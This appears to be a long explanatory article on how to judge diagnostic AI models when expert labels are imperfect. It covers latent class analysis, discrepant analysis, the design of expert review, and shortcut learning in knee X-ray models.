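With two tests in one population, these equations have five unknowns: the prevalence, two sensitivities and two specificities. The data consist of four counts, but only three are independent, because the fourth can be worked out from the total and the other three. Many different solutions therefore fit. For example, the table for the 1,000 patients would be the same if 20% were ill, the model was perfect and the panel had made 70 mistakes, or if 21% were ill, the panel was perfect and the model had made 70 mistakes.

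Hui and Walter solved this by applying both tests in a second population with a different prevalence. If each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations, the second population adds three independent observed proportions but only one unknown, its prevalence. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) counts the unknowns and observed proportions for other designs. A single population requires at least three tests.

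| Design | Unknowns | Independent observations |
|---|---|---|
| Two tests, one population | 5 | 3 |
| Two tests, two populations | 6 | 6 |
| Three tests, one population | 7 | 7 |

Suppose a second hospital also has 1,000 patients, but 400 of them are ill. If the model is perfect and the panel is as accurate as the first hospital's, both call 340 patients ill and both clear 570. The panel alone calls 30 ill, and the model alone calls 60 ill. If the panel were the perfect one, the model's sensitivity would have to be 81% at the first hospital and 340/370, or 92%, at the second, which contradicts the assumption that sensitivity stays the same. If the model is perfect, the panel has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95% at both hospitals, which is consistent with that assumption. There is always a second solution with "ill" and "healthy" swapped, as *Use of latent class models to accommodate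 inter-laboratory variation* notes, but it is usually absurd enough to reject at once.

Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Among 362 patients with culture-proven tuberculosis, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) used the method on two machine-learning models that classified breast tumours. Three of the four estimated error rates were within about 0.03 of the true ones, and the fourth was off by 0.10.

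The assumption that accuracy is the same in both populations is often doubtful. Hui and Walter suggested using different age groups as the populations, but Walter and Irwig point out that breast tissue changes with age, so the error rates of mammography may change too. A hospital where the disease is more common may also see more severe cases, which are easier to detect.

### When the model has learned from the experts

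The assumption of independent errors is a bigger problem for AI. Hui and Walter thought it reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. But a diagnostic model usually reads the same image as the experts and has learned from labels that they or their colleagues made, so it will tend to repeat their shared mistakes. Even if a model were trained on biopsy results, its errors would not be fully independent of the experts' errors, because a tumour that is barely visible on a scan is hard for both to detect. Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Class Analysis*, list early or mild disease among the common reasons why the errors of different tests are correlated.

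The noisy copy is an extreme case. At the second hospital the panel calls 370 patients ill, and the noisy copy again agrees with about 81% of the panel's "ill" labels and 96% of its "healthy" ones. Hui and Walter's equations have an exact solution for these data, in which the panel is 100% accurate and the noisy copy has a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 96%. The panel's actual sensitivity and specificity are 85% and 95%, and the noisy copy's are 69% and 92%. The analysis overestimates the accuracy of both the panel and the copy because it treats the panel's labels as the hidden truth.

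A more realistic model might correct half of the panel's mistakes, repeat the other half and make none of its own. Its true sensitivity would be 92.5% and its true specificity 97.5%. The same two-hospital analysis would rate this model as practically perfect, and would put the panel's sensitivity at about 92% and its specificity between 97% and 98%. It would correctly rank the model above the panel, but it would not detect the 35 mistakes they share at the first hospital, because nothing in the data distinguishes a shared mistake from a correct diagnosis.

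With more tests, shared errors also distort the estimates for tests that do not share them. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated four tests in 504 settings. Two of the tests tended to miss the same ill patients. An analysis that assumed the tests erred independently typically overestimated the sensitivity of these two by 9 percentage points, and sometimes by as much as 40. It also underestimated the prevalence of the disease and the specificity of the other two tests.

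Suppose researchers analyse the panel, the AI model and a blood test together. If the panel and the model miss the same ill patients, the analysis will tend to class those patients as healthy, and the blood test's correct detections will then look like false alarms. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, found a severe version of this when they simulated four similar blood tests and one independent culture. When the blood tests shared errors among ill patients and the analysis ignored this, the 95% interval for the culture's specificity contained the true value only 8.3% of the time.

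Walter and Irwig's own example shows how hard such a result is to interpret. Three readers looked for thickening of the lung lining on the chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers. In the latent class estimates, one reader missed 36% of cases, compared with 24% and 25% for the other two, and also had a higher rate of false alarms. Walter and Irwig suggest that this reader may have been less accurate or used different criteria, and that the other two may have shared errors. An AI model that disagreed with two similarly trained radiologists could score badly for any of these reasons.

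To allow for shared errors, the researchers would first have to detect them. When there are as many unknowns as observations, no data are left over to test the assumptions. With four tests there are some, and analysts commonly look for the pair of tests whose agreement the fitted model predicts worst. In simulations by Okkaoglu and colleagues, the most widely used check flagged the pair that shared errors 12.1% of the time and the two unrelated tests 64.9% of the time. Estimation usually fits most closely the pair with the highest agreement, which tends to be the pair with shared errors, so the misfit appears elsewhere. The check did work in some settings where the unrelated tests were much more accurate than the other two.

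An analyst can instead build shared errors into the model, but has to decide which tests share them and among which patients. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) cites a finding by Albert and Dodd that models with different assumptions about shared errors can fit the data equally well but give different accuracy estimates. According to Koukounari and colleagues, two common versions of the model are typically very hard to tell apart with ten tests or fewer. Keddie and colleagues compared six versions on data from 320 patients in Thailand with suspected melioidosis, a bacterial infection, and the estimated sensitivity of culture ranged from 60% to 74%.

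The newest methods have reduced the problem but not removed it. In *Latent Class Log-Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) obtained much better estimates when they specified which tests shared errors. When this had to be estimated from the data, the analysis did reasonably well if errors were shared only among ill patients or only among healthy ones, but it often failed to converge on an answer in more complicated cases.

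Latent class models are still worth using. Keddie and colleagues found that even a version that wrongly assumed independence did much better than treating an imperfect test as perfect, as scoring against the consensus does. Koukounari and colleagues recommend establishing the true diagnosis for some patients and including those results in the analysis. For an AI model trained on expert labels, this may be the only way to find the mistakes it shares with the experts.

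### A latent class need not be the disease

The hidden classes are the division of patients that best accounts for the agreement among the tests, and a researcher has to name them. *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy* describes the method as defining the true state of the target condition by the two classes, then measuring each test against them. But Hui and Walter's two skin tests both provoke a reaction to tuberculin, which can also occur in people who were infected long ago and never fell ill. Their hidden class is therefore better described as "people who react to tuberculin" than as "people with active tuberculosis".

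*Molecular, parasitological and clinical diagnosis of female genital schistosomiasis*, a study of a disease caused by a parasitic worm, has the same difficulty. It combined a genetic test, a visual examination of the genital tract and a search for worm eggs in urine, and defined the hidden class as the genital disease. Eggs in urine mainly indicate an active infection, which can exist without genital disease. The researchers had a sensible reason to include the urine test, since the infection causes the disease, but the class they found might be closer to "infected" than to "has genital disease".

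This matters when a model may have found a better disease category, as the survival-trained model that splits the "acinar" lung tumours may have. If researchers analyse its diagnoses together with those of a panel of pathologists and two models trained on pathologists' labels, three of the four sources will use the old boundary. The hidden classes will then follow that boundary, and the survival-trained model will look inaccurate. With three survival-trained models and one panel, the classes would probably follow the new boundary and the pathologists would look inaccurate. Neither result would show which boundary is more useful for treating patients.

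### Scoring against uncertain labels

Another approach is to score models in a way that accounts for uncertainty in the labels, which majority voting hides. When models are scored against a majority label, one that agrees with two of five experts is penalized as much as one that agrees with none. David Stutz and colleagues showed in 2023, using skin conditions, that ignoring this uncertainty makes models look better than they are. Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, found that accounting for confidence in the labels substantially changed the ranking of models on medical imaging benchmarks. They recommend that developers release every expert's label and that evaluators score models against the full distribution of those labels.

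In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (January 2026), Elangovan, Xu and colleagues explained why uncertain labels hide differences in skill. If three of five doctors chose the majority label, another doctor from the same group should match it about 60% of the time. On 100 such cases, that doctor has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of matching 80 or more labels. Someone guessing at random would match about 50, close to the doctor's expected 60.

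They tested this on 500 chest X-rays from CheXpert, using labels that five radiologists had assigned individually rather than those that software had extracted from reports. They compared three other radiologists with four general-purpose AI models, all since superseded. For tubes, pacemakers and other devices, the five labelling radiologists were unanimous on 345 X-rays. On these, the three other radiologists averaged 98% accuracy and Gemini 3 reached 72%. On the 50 X-rays where the vote was three to two, the figures were 67% and 62%, so a large difference in ability had almost disappeared from the scores. Gemini 3 beat the weaker Gemini 2.5 on unanimous cases but appeared to do worse than it on these divided ones.

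Elangovan and colleagues also report that Gemini 3 nearly matched the radiologists at identifying enlarged hearts across all 500 X-rays. On the 162 unanimous X-rays, however, its F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are correct, was half theirs (0.35 against 0.70). This gap is less impressive than it looks, because only about six of those X-rays showed an enlarged heart. Gemini 3's accuracy on them was 91%, against 98% for the radiologists.

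They recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement among the experts, which can expose the noisy copy. Suppose the panel in the 1,000-patient example has five members, who were unanimous on 800 patients and split three to two on the other 200. Suppose also that 60 of the panel's 70 mistakes are among the split cases. The perfect model will disagree with the panel on 30% of the split cases and just over 1% of the unanimous ones, while the noisy copy, whose changes fall at random, will disagree on about 7% of each. But a mediocre model that makes more errors on difficult scans would also disagree mostly on the split cases, and could produce the same percentages as the perfect model.

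Partial credit narrows the gap between the perfect model and the exact copy but doesn't close it. If each diagnosis earns the share of the five votes it received, the exact copy earns 920 points out of 1,000, the perfect model 898 and the noisy copy about 861. The exact copy will always come first under this rule, because no diagnosis can earn more than the one with the most votes.

The perfect model loses 10 of its 22 points on the 10 patients whom all five experts got wrong. A better disease category would probably cause many such disagreements. Pathologists who have learned the same definition of an acinar tumour will agree on typical cases, and a model that draws the boundary elsewhere may contradict all of them. Elangovan and colleagues regard unanimous cases as the most reliable for judging a model, which is reasonable when testing how well it applies the experts' definition. If the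 definition itself is in doubt, those cases will count most heavily against a model that has improved on it.

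## Having experts review the disputed cases

Scoring a model against expert labels cannot show whether the model or the labels are right when they disagree, so the obvious next step is to have other experts review those cases. When researchers did this with bowel polyps, the experts overwhelmingly agreed with the model.

In *Reliable classification of polyps based on artificial intelligence*, Julbo, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) trained a model called POLARIS on 15,079 tissue slides from the UK bowel cancer screening programme, using the recorded diagnoses as labels. The model is meant to screen out samples that a pathologist doesn't need to see, which are normal tissue and tubular adenomas (a common benign polyp) with low-grade dysplasia, meaning only mildly abnormal cells. In a test on 10,842 slides from a hospital in Cheltenham, it flagged 98.9% of the samples recorded as cancer or high-grade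 dysplasia (severely abnormal cells) and cleared 83.0% of those recorded as normal or low-grade.

The researchers then selected the cases in which the model and the recorded diagnosis differed most. Three experienced pathologists assessed them independently, without seeing the model's output, and then agreed on a diagnosis. In 92.5% of the cases, they agreed with the model rather than the recorded diagnosis. Zuraw says in *POLARIS*, a podcast episode about the study, that there were 40 cases, which means the panel agreed with the model in 37. One of the 40 slides was recorded as normal tissue, but the model gave it a high probability of cancer or high-grade dysplasia, and the panel agreed with the model.

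With 40 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to 98%. Even 80% would be strong evidence that the hospital's records contained serious mistakes and that the model could find some of them.

### Why the 92.5% does not apply to ordinary disagreements

The panel reviewed only 40 cases, an unusual selection that made up fewer than one in ten of the disagreements. The confidence interval that Julbo and colleagues give for the 83.0% implies that about 3,000 samples were recorded as normal or low-grade, so the model must have flagged roughly 500 of them. Their overall accuracy figure also implies that the model cleared about 10% of the samples that, according to the records, should have gone to a pathologist.

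These were also the disputes in which a good model is most likely to be right. Suppose the model's probabilities are accurate, so that 99% of the samples it rates at 99% are high-grade, and that pathologists misdiagnose 5% of all samples. Of 10,000 samples rated at 99%, 9,900 are high-grade, and pathologists will wrongly call 495 of them low-grade. The other 100 are low-grade, and pathologists will correctly diagnose 95 of them. The model is right in 495 of these 590 disputes, or 84%.

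Among 10,000 samples that the model rates 60% likely to be high-grade, pathologists will wrongly call 300 of the 6,000 high-grade samples low-grade, and correctly call 3,800 of the other 4,000 low-grade. If the model calls everything above 50% high-grade, it is right in only 300 of 4,100 disputes, or 7%. Pathologists probably make more mistakes on borderline samples, but even if they misdiagnosed 30% of them, the model would be right in only 39% of the disputes.

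Many ordinary disputes about polyps also have no clear answer. *Evaluation of a Deep Neural Network for Automated Classification of Colorectal Polyps* reports an average kappa of 0.67 to 0.72 among five specialists naming the type of polyp, and cites earlier studies with values from 0.31 to 0.55. A different panel could easily reverse some verdicts on such cases.

New tests do less well when nearly all the disputed cases are reviewed. In the Aberdeen mammography project, reviewers dismissed all but 55 of the AI system's 1,345 extra flags. *A retrospective evaluation of the Euroarray STI-11 multiplex system* reports that a new test for sexually transmitted infections disagreed with earlier laboratory results on 53 of 313 samples. A third test, run on 52 of these, supported the new test in 34 (65%).

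### Rescoring a model after the review

After such a review, researchers could correct the labels that the panel rejected and score the model again, which is called *discrepant analysis*. Julbo and colleagues avoided this, since their main accuracy figures come from the original diagnoses.

Discrepant analysis can raise a model's agreement with the labels but not lower it, because the reviewers re-examine only the disputed cases. Suppose a model agrees with the experts on 930 of 1,000 cases, or 93%. If a review panel decided the other 70 by coin toss, it would side with the model about 35 times, raising the agreement to about 96.5%.

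Even flawless reviewers would miss the mistakes that the model shares with the experts who labelled the data, because they would see only the disputed cases. The noisy copy from the previous section, a panel's labels with 70 random changes, was right in only about 9 of its 70 disputes and repeated the panel's other 61 mistakes. A flawless review would raise its score from 93% to 93.9%, although its true accuracy is only 87.8%. The exact copy of the panel's labels would have no disputes to review. It would keep its score of 100% despite being wrong about 70 patients, and the perfect model would have the same score after the review.

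The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told manufacturers not to use discrepant analysis in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). The guidance gives an example with 220 patients, in which a new test and an older one disagree about nine. A reliable third test supports the new test in eight of the nine. Changing those eight labels raises the agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%. But both tests are wrong about seven of the patients on whom they agree, including six who have the disease.

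| | Scored against the older test | After discrepant analysis | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the new test | 90.9% | 97.8% | 86.3% |
| Specificity of the new test | 97.2% | 100% | 99.4% |

In this example, discrepant analysis made the estimate of sensitivity less accurate and the estimate of specificity more accurate. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, explain that it is generally unpredictable whether an estimate will become more accurate. The revised figures are always higher than the originals, but they can be closer to the truth or further from it.

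### The dispute over chlamydia tests

Researchers argued about this in the 1990s while evaluating new tests for chlamydia, a sexually transmitted infection. The established test, culture, involved growing the bacteria from a swab, and it misses many infections. The new tests copied the bacteria's DNA until there was enough to detect. As *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* explains, a more sensitive test will be positive for many infected people whom the older test misses. Researchers therefore ran further tests on samples that were positive on the new test but negative by culture, and reclassified the patients whose infection they could confirm.

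In 1997 A. Hadgu criticised these evaluations as biased in *Bias in the evaluation of DNA‐amplification tests for detecting Chlamydia trachomatis*, published in *Statistics in Medicine*. The chlamydia researchers Chernesky, Sellors and Mahony responded in a 1998 letter with the same title. Schachter, Stamm and Quinn, also chlamydia researchers, had discussed the method in *The Lancet* in *Discrepant analysis and screening for Chlamydia trachomatis* (1996). Hawkins and colleagues describe the debate as partly about whether discrepant analysis was the lesser of two evils. Scoring a new test against culture alone usually made it look worse than it was, and selective retesting pushed the estimates up, so the two biases might roughly cancel.

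A made-up example shows why both sides had reasonable arguments. Suppose 100 of 1,000 women are infected. Culture detects 70 of them and gives no false positives. The new test detects 90 but wrongly flags 18 of the 900 healthy women, a specificity of 98%. If the two tests miss infections independently, the new test detects 63 of the 70 cases culture found and 27 of the 30 it missed. Scored against culture, the new test has a sensitivity of 90%, the correct figure, but a specificity of only 95.2%, because the 27 extra infections count as false positives. Confirming those 27 and moving them to the infected group corrects the specificity to 98.0% but inflates the sensitivity to 92.8%.

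The outcome is worse when both tests miss the same people, which can happen when a swab picks up too few bacteria for either test to detect. If all ten women whom the new test missed were among the 30 whom culture missed, its measured sensitivity would be 100% both before and after the retesting. A diagnostic AI model is closer to this situation because it tends to make the same mistakes as the experts.

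Researchers kept using discrepant analysis after it was criticised. In *Prevalence of Chlamydia infection among women visiting a gynaecology outpatient department*, a new test's specificity rises from 88.6% to 93.6% after discrepant analysis. *Clinical Performance of the Xpert® CT/NG Test*, from 2022, reports 100% sensitivity for chlamydia in urine "after discrepant resolution", although DNA sequencing had supported the new test in only 3 of the 11 disputed urine samples. *Evaluation of the performance of nucleic acid amplification tests (NAATs)*, a review of tests for chlamydia and gonorrhoea, warns that discrepant analysis may have made published accuracy figures too high.

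### A new panel is a rival standard

Having a new panel relabel every case removes the bias towards the model, but the new labels may be no better than the old ones.

In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) tested whether AI help made people better at recognising osteoarthritis. Fifty-one Hungarian high-school students judged 50 knee X-rays with and without help from a model that was deliberately only 70% accurate. The X-rays came from a public collection that grades osteoarthritis from 0 to 4. Half were grade 0, counted as healthy, and half were grades 2 to 4, counted as diseased. The researchers left out grade 1, the doubtful cases. Measured against the public labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% without help to 65.3% with it, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.002).

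One radiologist and two radiologists in training then graded the same X-rays without seeing the public labels, the model's predictions or the students' answers. They gave 23 of the 50 a grade of 1. On the other 27, the students were right 78.4% of the time without help and 80.8% with it, and the benefit was no longer significant in the main analysis (p = 0.178).

Much of the change came from dropping the 23 doubtful X-rays rather than from better labels. On the remaining 27, the benefit was not significant with the original labels either (p = 0.087). A fairer comparison keeps all 50 X-rays and changes only the labels. In that comparison, the benefit almost disappeared when grade 1 counted as healthy (p = 0.841) and was not significant when grade 1 counted as diseased (p = 0.271). There may still have been a small real benefit, because Baltay and colleagues found that the students' accuracy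 on the 27 X-rays was 1.5 percentage points higher just after seeing the model's prediction than just before (p = 0.046).

Most of the original gain came from the X-rays that the new panel found doubtful. Seeing the model's prediction raised the students' agreement with the public labels by 7.7 points on those 23 X-rays and by 2.5 points on the rest. The model had learned from other X-rays in the same collection, so the students may have been learning from it how that collection's graders handled borderline knees.

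There is little reason to trust the new panel more than the old one. Its three members agreed poorly before discussion, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.181 on the full scale and 0.381 on whether a knee was healthy or diseased. Their grades averaged 1.43, against 1.22 for the public labels, so they may have had a lower threshold for disease. Some X-rays with identical sets of individual grades received different final grades after discussion. None of the 50 X-rays had started with a grade of 1 (doubtful), so every X-ray the panel gave that grade counted as a changed label. Baltay and colleagues named the new labels the "Platinum Standard" but acknowledge that the labels are a competing standard and not a demonstrated improvement.

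The POLARIS panel was probably more reliable, since a disagreement between "normal" and "cancer" is easier to settle than one between neighbouring grades of arthritis. But that panel had trouble with borderline tissue too. Zuraw describes a slide that the pathologists had agreed was high-grade and the model had cleared. When they looked at it again months later, knowing the earlier results, two of the three leaned towards low-grade, so a case that had counted as the model's mistake was now undecided.

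### How to run a sound review

Before anyone knows which cases are disputed, researchers should write down how to choose the cases, how many readers must agree, and what evidence is enough to overturn a label. The FDA recommends that experts construct any new reference standard independently of the new test's results, and ideally before collecting any samples. A written rule would also have prevented the knee panel from giving different final grades to X-rays with the same individual grades.

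The review should include all the disputed cases or, if there are too many, a random sample. Forty random disputes from Cheltenham would have revealed more about the model's ordinary disagreements than the 40 most extreme ones did.

The review should also include a random sample of the cases on which the model and the original experts agreed, since this is the only way to find their shared mistakes. Hawkins and colleagues give an example with 3,000 samples, on which a new test and an older one agree 2,200 times. Researchers run a perfect but expensive third test on 200 samples from each of the four combinations of results. They then weight each group by its real size, because disputed samples make up half of those checked but only 27% of the total. The new test's estimated sensitivity is 95.6%, compared with 90% when scored against the older test. This procedure takes 800 expensive tests,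 while a simple random sample would take about 1,450 for the same precision.

Mixing in agreed cases also helps to keep the readers from knowing which cases are disputed. If they know that every case is disputed, they may look harder for disease than usual, which would favour a model that mostly flags patients the original experts called healthy. For the same reason, they should not see the model's output or the original label, and the disputed and agreed cases should look alike.

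The readers should not include the people who made the original labels, who might repeat their mistakes or recognise the cases. The FDA warns that repeating either of the original tests provides no useful information about performance. New readers will also tend to overlook whatever is hard to see in the image, so they need more information than the first readers had, such as further tissue sections, later scans or laboratory results. The Euroarray researchers ran their third test on the same DNA preparation, so it could not have detected a problem with the preparation. Pathologists who re-examined brain tumours that a classifier had placed in a different category were able to use additional molecular tests.

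Extra information is especially important when the model may have found a better disease category, because new readers who learned the old definition will apply it, however many there are.

Expert reviewers need to be able to answer "undecidable". If the knee panel had been forced to choose, we wouldn't know that it found almost half the X-rays doubtful. The FDA warns against discarding unclear results from the test under evaluation and suggests calculating the scores twice, counting the unclear results first as positive and then as negative. Researchers can treat undecidable labels in a similar way, counting them all for the model and then all against it.

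Suppose a model and a panel disagree on 70 of 1,000 cases, and new readers review those 70 along with 100 of the 930 agreed cases. In the disputed cases, the readers side with the model in 40 and the panel in 20, and find 10 undecidable. If their other 60 verdicts are correct, the model was more accurate than the panel, making 10 to 30 fewer mistakes depending on how the undecidable cases are counted.

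If the readers also reject 4 of the 100 agreed diagnoses, the model and the panel probably share about 37 mistakes among the 930. The model's accuracy is then about 93% to 94%, compared with the 97% to 98% that discrepant analysis would have given. A sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate, and the number of shared mistakes could plausibly be between 10 and 90.

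## Checking that the model is not using irrelevant cues

Expert reviewers can settle a dispute only if they can see what the model responded to. Sometimes they can't, because the model's output depends on a pattern that no radiologist knows how to look for. The pattern may be a sign of disease that doctors have overlooked, or it may be a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the label in the data but has nothing to do with the disease.

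Shortcuts are common in medical images. *SHORTKIT-ML*, which presents a toolkit for detecting them, cites models that used chest drains as a sign of a collapsed lung, although doctors insert the drain to treat the collapse. In another of its examples, the scanner's identity perfectly predicted hip fracture labels. *RoentMod* lists three established causes of shortcuts in chest X-rays: hospitals and wards differ both in how their images look and in how ill their patients are; images reveal age, sex and body size; and images show devices such as pacemakers and tubes, which can stand in for a disease.

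Two research groups used public knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a ten-year US study of people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or were at risk of it. One group used them to look for an overlooked source of pain, and the other used them to show how easily such a search can go wrong.

### A model trained on patients' pain

Radiologists usually grade osteoarthritis on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which was also used in the 2026 relabelling of knee images. The grade predicts pain poorly. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade, and researchers had mostly attributed the difference to causes outside the knee, such as stress. Another possible explanation is that the scale, which was developed decades ago from studies of white British patients, misses some painful damage.

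In 2021, US researchers tested this second explanation by training a network to predict each patient's own pain score from the X-ray. The score runs from 0 for extreme pain to 100 for none. They trained the network on 2,877 patients and tested it on 1,295 others. Its predictions explained 16% of the variance in pain, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grade.

The difference was much larger for the racial gap. Black patients scored 10.6 points worse on average than the other patients, nearly all of whom were white. To find out how much of this gap a measure of severity could explain, the researchers fitted the equation

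$$\text{pain} = a + b \cdot \text{Black} + c \cdot \text{severity}$$

where "Black" is 1 for Black patients and 0 for everyone else. The size of $b$ is the gap that remains between patients with equal severity. With the radiologists' grade as the measure of severity, the remaining gap was 9.7 points, so the grade explained 9% of the original. With the network's predictions it was 6.1 points, so they explained 43%.

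If the network is measuring damage in the knee, its predictions could define severe osteoarthritis better than the grade does, and using them would affect treatment. The researchers simulated a rule that made patients eligible for a knee replacement if they had severe pain and severe osteoarthritis. Using the network's predictions instead of the grade raised the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11% to 22%.

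### A model trained on beer and refried beans

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained simple networks on the same collection to predict which patients avoided beer or refried beans. A knee X-ray can't show either, but the networks reached an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. Hill and colleagues linked these results to several confounding variables. *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, a summary from the researchers' own institution, Dartmouth Health, mentions differences in X-ray equipment and clinical site markers, and says a network could even learn the year an X-ray was taken.

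In *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain* (Hill, Byrum and colleagues, 2023), the same group had earlier used a network of the same type to predict pain from these X-rays. It reached an AUC of 0.78 for extreme pain, not far above the later result for beer. The comparison is rough because only about 2% of the test X-rays came from knees with extreme pain, but it shows that an AUC in the 0.70s is weak evidence that a network has found something in the joint.

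The clinical centre alone could produce such a result. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, trained a network that identified the centre from these X-rays with over 95% accuracy, and they found that patients and outcomes differed considerably between centres. Suppose two centres each contribute the same number of patients, and 70% avoid beer at the first but only 30% at the second. A network that recognises the centre and nothing else will give everyone at the first centre the higher score. Its AUC, counting ties as half, is

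$$0.7 \times 0.7 + \tfrac12(0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7) = 0.70$$

Within either centre its AUC is 0.5, no better than chance.

The network may have predicted beer drinking partly from differences in patients' anatomy. Men on average drink more beer than women and have larger knees. Predictions based on bone size would use real anatomy, but they would not show that beer affects the knee. A pain model could use sex or body weight in the same way.

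Removing the cues is difficult. In their 2023 study, Hill and colleagues cropped each image to a 14-centimetre square around the joint, partly to keep site-specific marks out of the training data. By 2024 they had concluded that pre-processing cannot simply remove the features behind shortcuts. According to Dartmouth Health, when they blocked one cue, the network learned another it had not used before.

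### Would the pain model's checks have caught the beer network?

The pain model's developers checked for shortcuts in several ways. The table lists the result of each check and which of the cues available to the beer network that check could have detected.

| Check | Result for the pain model | Cues it could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Sort predictions into five bins, the same sizes as the five grades | Explained 15% of the variance in pain (grade: 10%) | None |
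| Test within racial, income and education groups | Predicted pain better than the grade in all six groups | Race or social class, if the network used nothing else |
| Train at four recruitment sites, test at the fifth | Explained 13% of the variance (grade: 10%) and 31% of the racial gap (grade: 7%) | Marks found at only one site |
| Map the image regions that affect the prediction | Mainly the joint and its surroundings | Letters and markers away from the joint |
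| Adjust for site, visit, age, sex, weight, drinking and other records | Predictions still strongly related to pain | The recorded factors |
| Adjust for 19 known radiological features | Predictions still strongly related to pain | None |

Sorting the predictions into five bins was meant to make the comparison with the grade fair, because a continuous score can carry more information than five grades. The binned predictions matched the grade for only 49% of knees, so the network had ordered patients differently, not just scored them on a finer scale. Predictions about beer would pass the same check, because binning them would not remove the information about the scanner.

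Training the network at four sites and testing it at the fifth is a stricter check, because the network cannot have learned from a marker used only at the fifth. But sites may own the same make of machine, and all of them X-rayed patients at yearly visits, so cues from the equipment or the date could carry over. The share of the racial gap explained was also lower in this test (31%) than in the main analysis (43%). Part of the original result may have come from differences between sites, or the network may have learned less because it was trained on fewer patients.

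Statistical adjustment deals with the date more directly. Before any adjustment, a one-point difference in the prediction went with a 0.94-point difference in pain. After the developers adjusted for the recruitment site, the visit, drinking and other personal characteristics, the figure was 0.77. These factors explained 32% of the variance in the network's predictions, so they can't account for most of what it was measuring. However, the developers did not adjust for equipment. They did adjust for weight and old injuries, which can both damage a knee, so the adjustment may have removed some real signal too.

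To map the important regions, the developers covered one small area of the X-ray at a time and recorded how much the prediction changed. The joint mattered most, which makes it unlikely that the network was using a printed marker. But a different X-ray machine can change the contrast or grain of the whole image, including the joint, so the map can't rule out that the network was using those differences. The beans network also came with maps, which *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* calls "spurious".

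The 19 known features, which included the grade, explained 73% of the variance in the network's predictions. Adjusting for them changed the 0.94 only slightly, to 0.95, so the network was doing more than reweighting what radiologists had recorded. However, a network that recognised the scanner would also pass this check, because the scanner is not a radiological feature. Radiologists had also assessed most of the 19 features only in patients who developed visible osteoarthritis at some point, and the developers entered zero for everyone else. Some of the apparently new signal may therefore come from known features that radiologists had not recorded.

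For 22% of the observations, radiologists had also scored an MRI scan, which shows cartilage and other soft tissue that an X-ray doesn't. In this subset, the network's predictions explained 52% of the racial gap in pain and the MRI scores only 2%. This result is hard to interpret. The MRI scoring system may overlook the same kind of damage as the X-ray grade, but if the extra pain came from the knee, one might expect a more detailed picture of the knee to explain more than 2% of it.

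### Recognising race could explain the racial gap

The check within racial groups shows that the network did more than recognise race, but it does not rule out that some of the 43% came from using race as a shortcut. Networks can recognise a patient's race from chest X-rays and other scans, as *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* notes, so a network could well do the same with knee scans.

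Suppose Black and white patients have equally damaged knees, but Black patients report 10 points more pain for reasons outside the knee. A network that measures the damage and also recognises race will make the smallest errors if it predicts 10 points more pain for a Black patient than for a white patient with the same damage. In the equation above, $b$ then falls to zero, and the network appears to explain the whole gap. Its predictions still follow the damage within each racial group, so it passes the check, and adjusting for race doesn't weaken the link between its predictions and pain.

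The best evidence that the network does not rely on recognising race comes from an experiment that the developers ran for another purpose. They retrained the network without any Black patients, so it had almost no opportunity to learn a link between being Black and being in pain. It still explained roughly 20% of the racial gap, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large but diverse groups explained 4.9 times as much as the grade. The developers concluded that diverse data help a network learn what causes pain in underserved patients. That may be right, but the diverse networks would also have done better if they had learned to recognise race. The 20% is therefore a safer estimate than the 43%, and it is still about twice what the grade explained.

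A direct test would be to subtract the average pain score of each patient's racial group from the patient's own score before training. Recognising race would then not help the network predict the scores. If its predictions still explained much of the original racial gap in pain, the network would have to be using something that also varies with pain among patients of the same race.

### No outside replication by late 2026

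The pain model's developers wrote in 2021 that their findings needed validation in independent populations. No published study appears to have repeated the 43% result outside the Osteoarthritis Initiative. The pain network that Hill and colleagues trained in 2023 explained 14% of the variance in pain, close to the original model's 16%, but it also used Osteoarthritis Initiative data, so it could have relied on the same shortcuts.

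*Emory Knee Radiograph Dataset* (Price, Adleberg and colleagues, 2024) describes data that could be used for a replication. The dataset has 503,261 X-rays from 83,011 patients at four hospitals, and 40% of the patients are Black. Many records include pain scores from 0 to 10, and knee pain averaged 4.7 for Black patients and 3.6 for white patients.

Chavoshi, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Pre-trained Medical Image Embeddings for Knee Pain Score Prediction*, predicted pain from the X-rays of 17,157 of these patients. The typical error was about 2.5 points, and accuracy was similar across racial groups. They built new models instead of testing the 2021 one and did not report how much of the racial gap the predictions explained.

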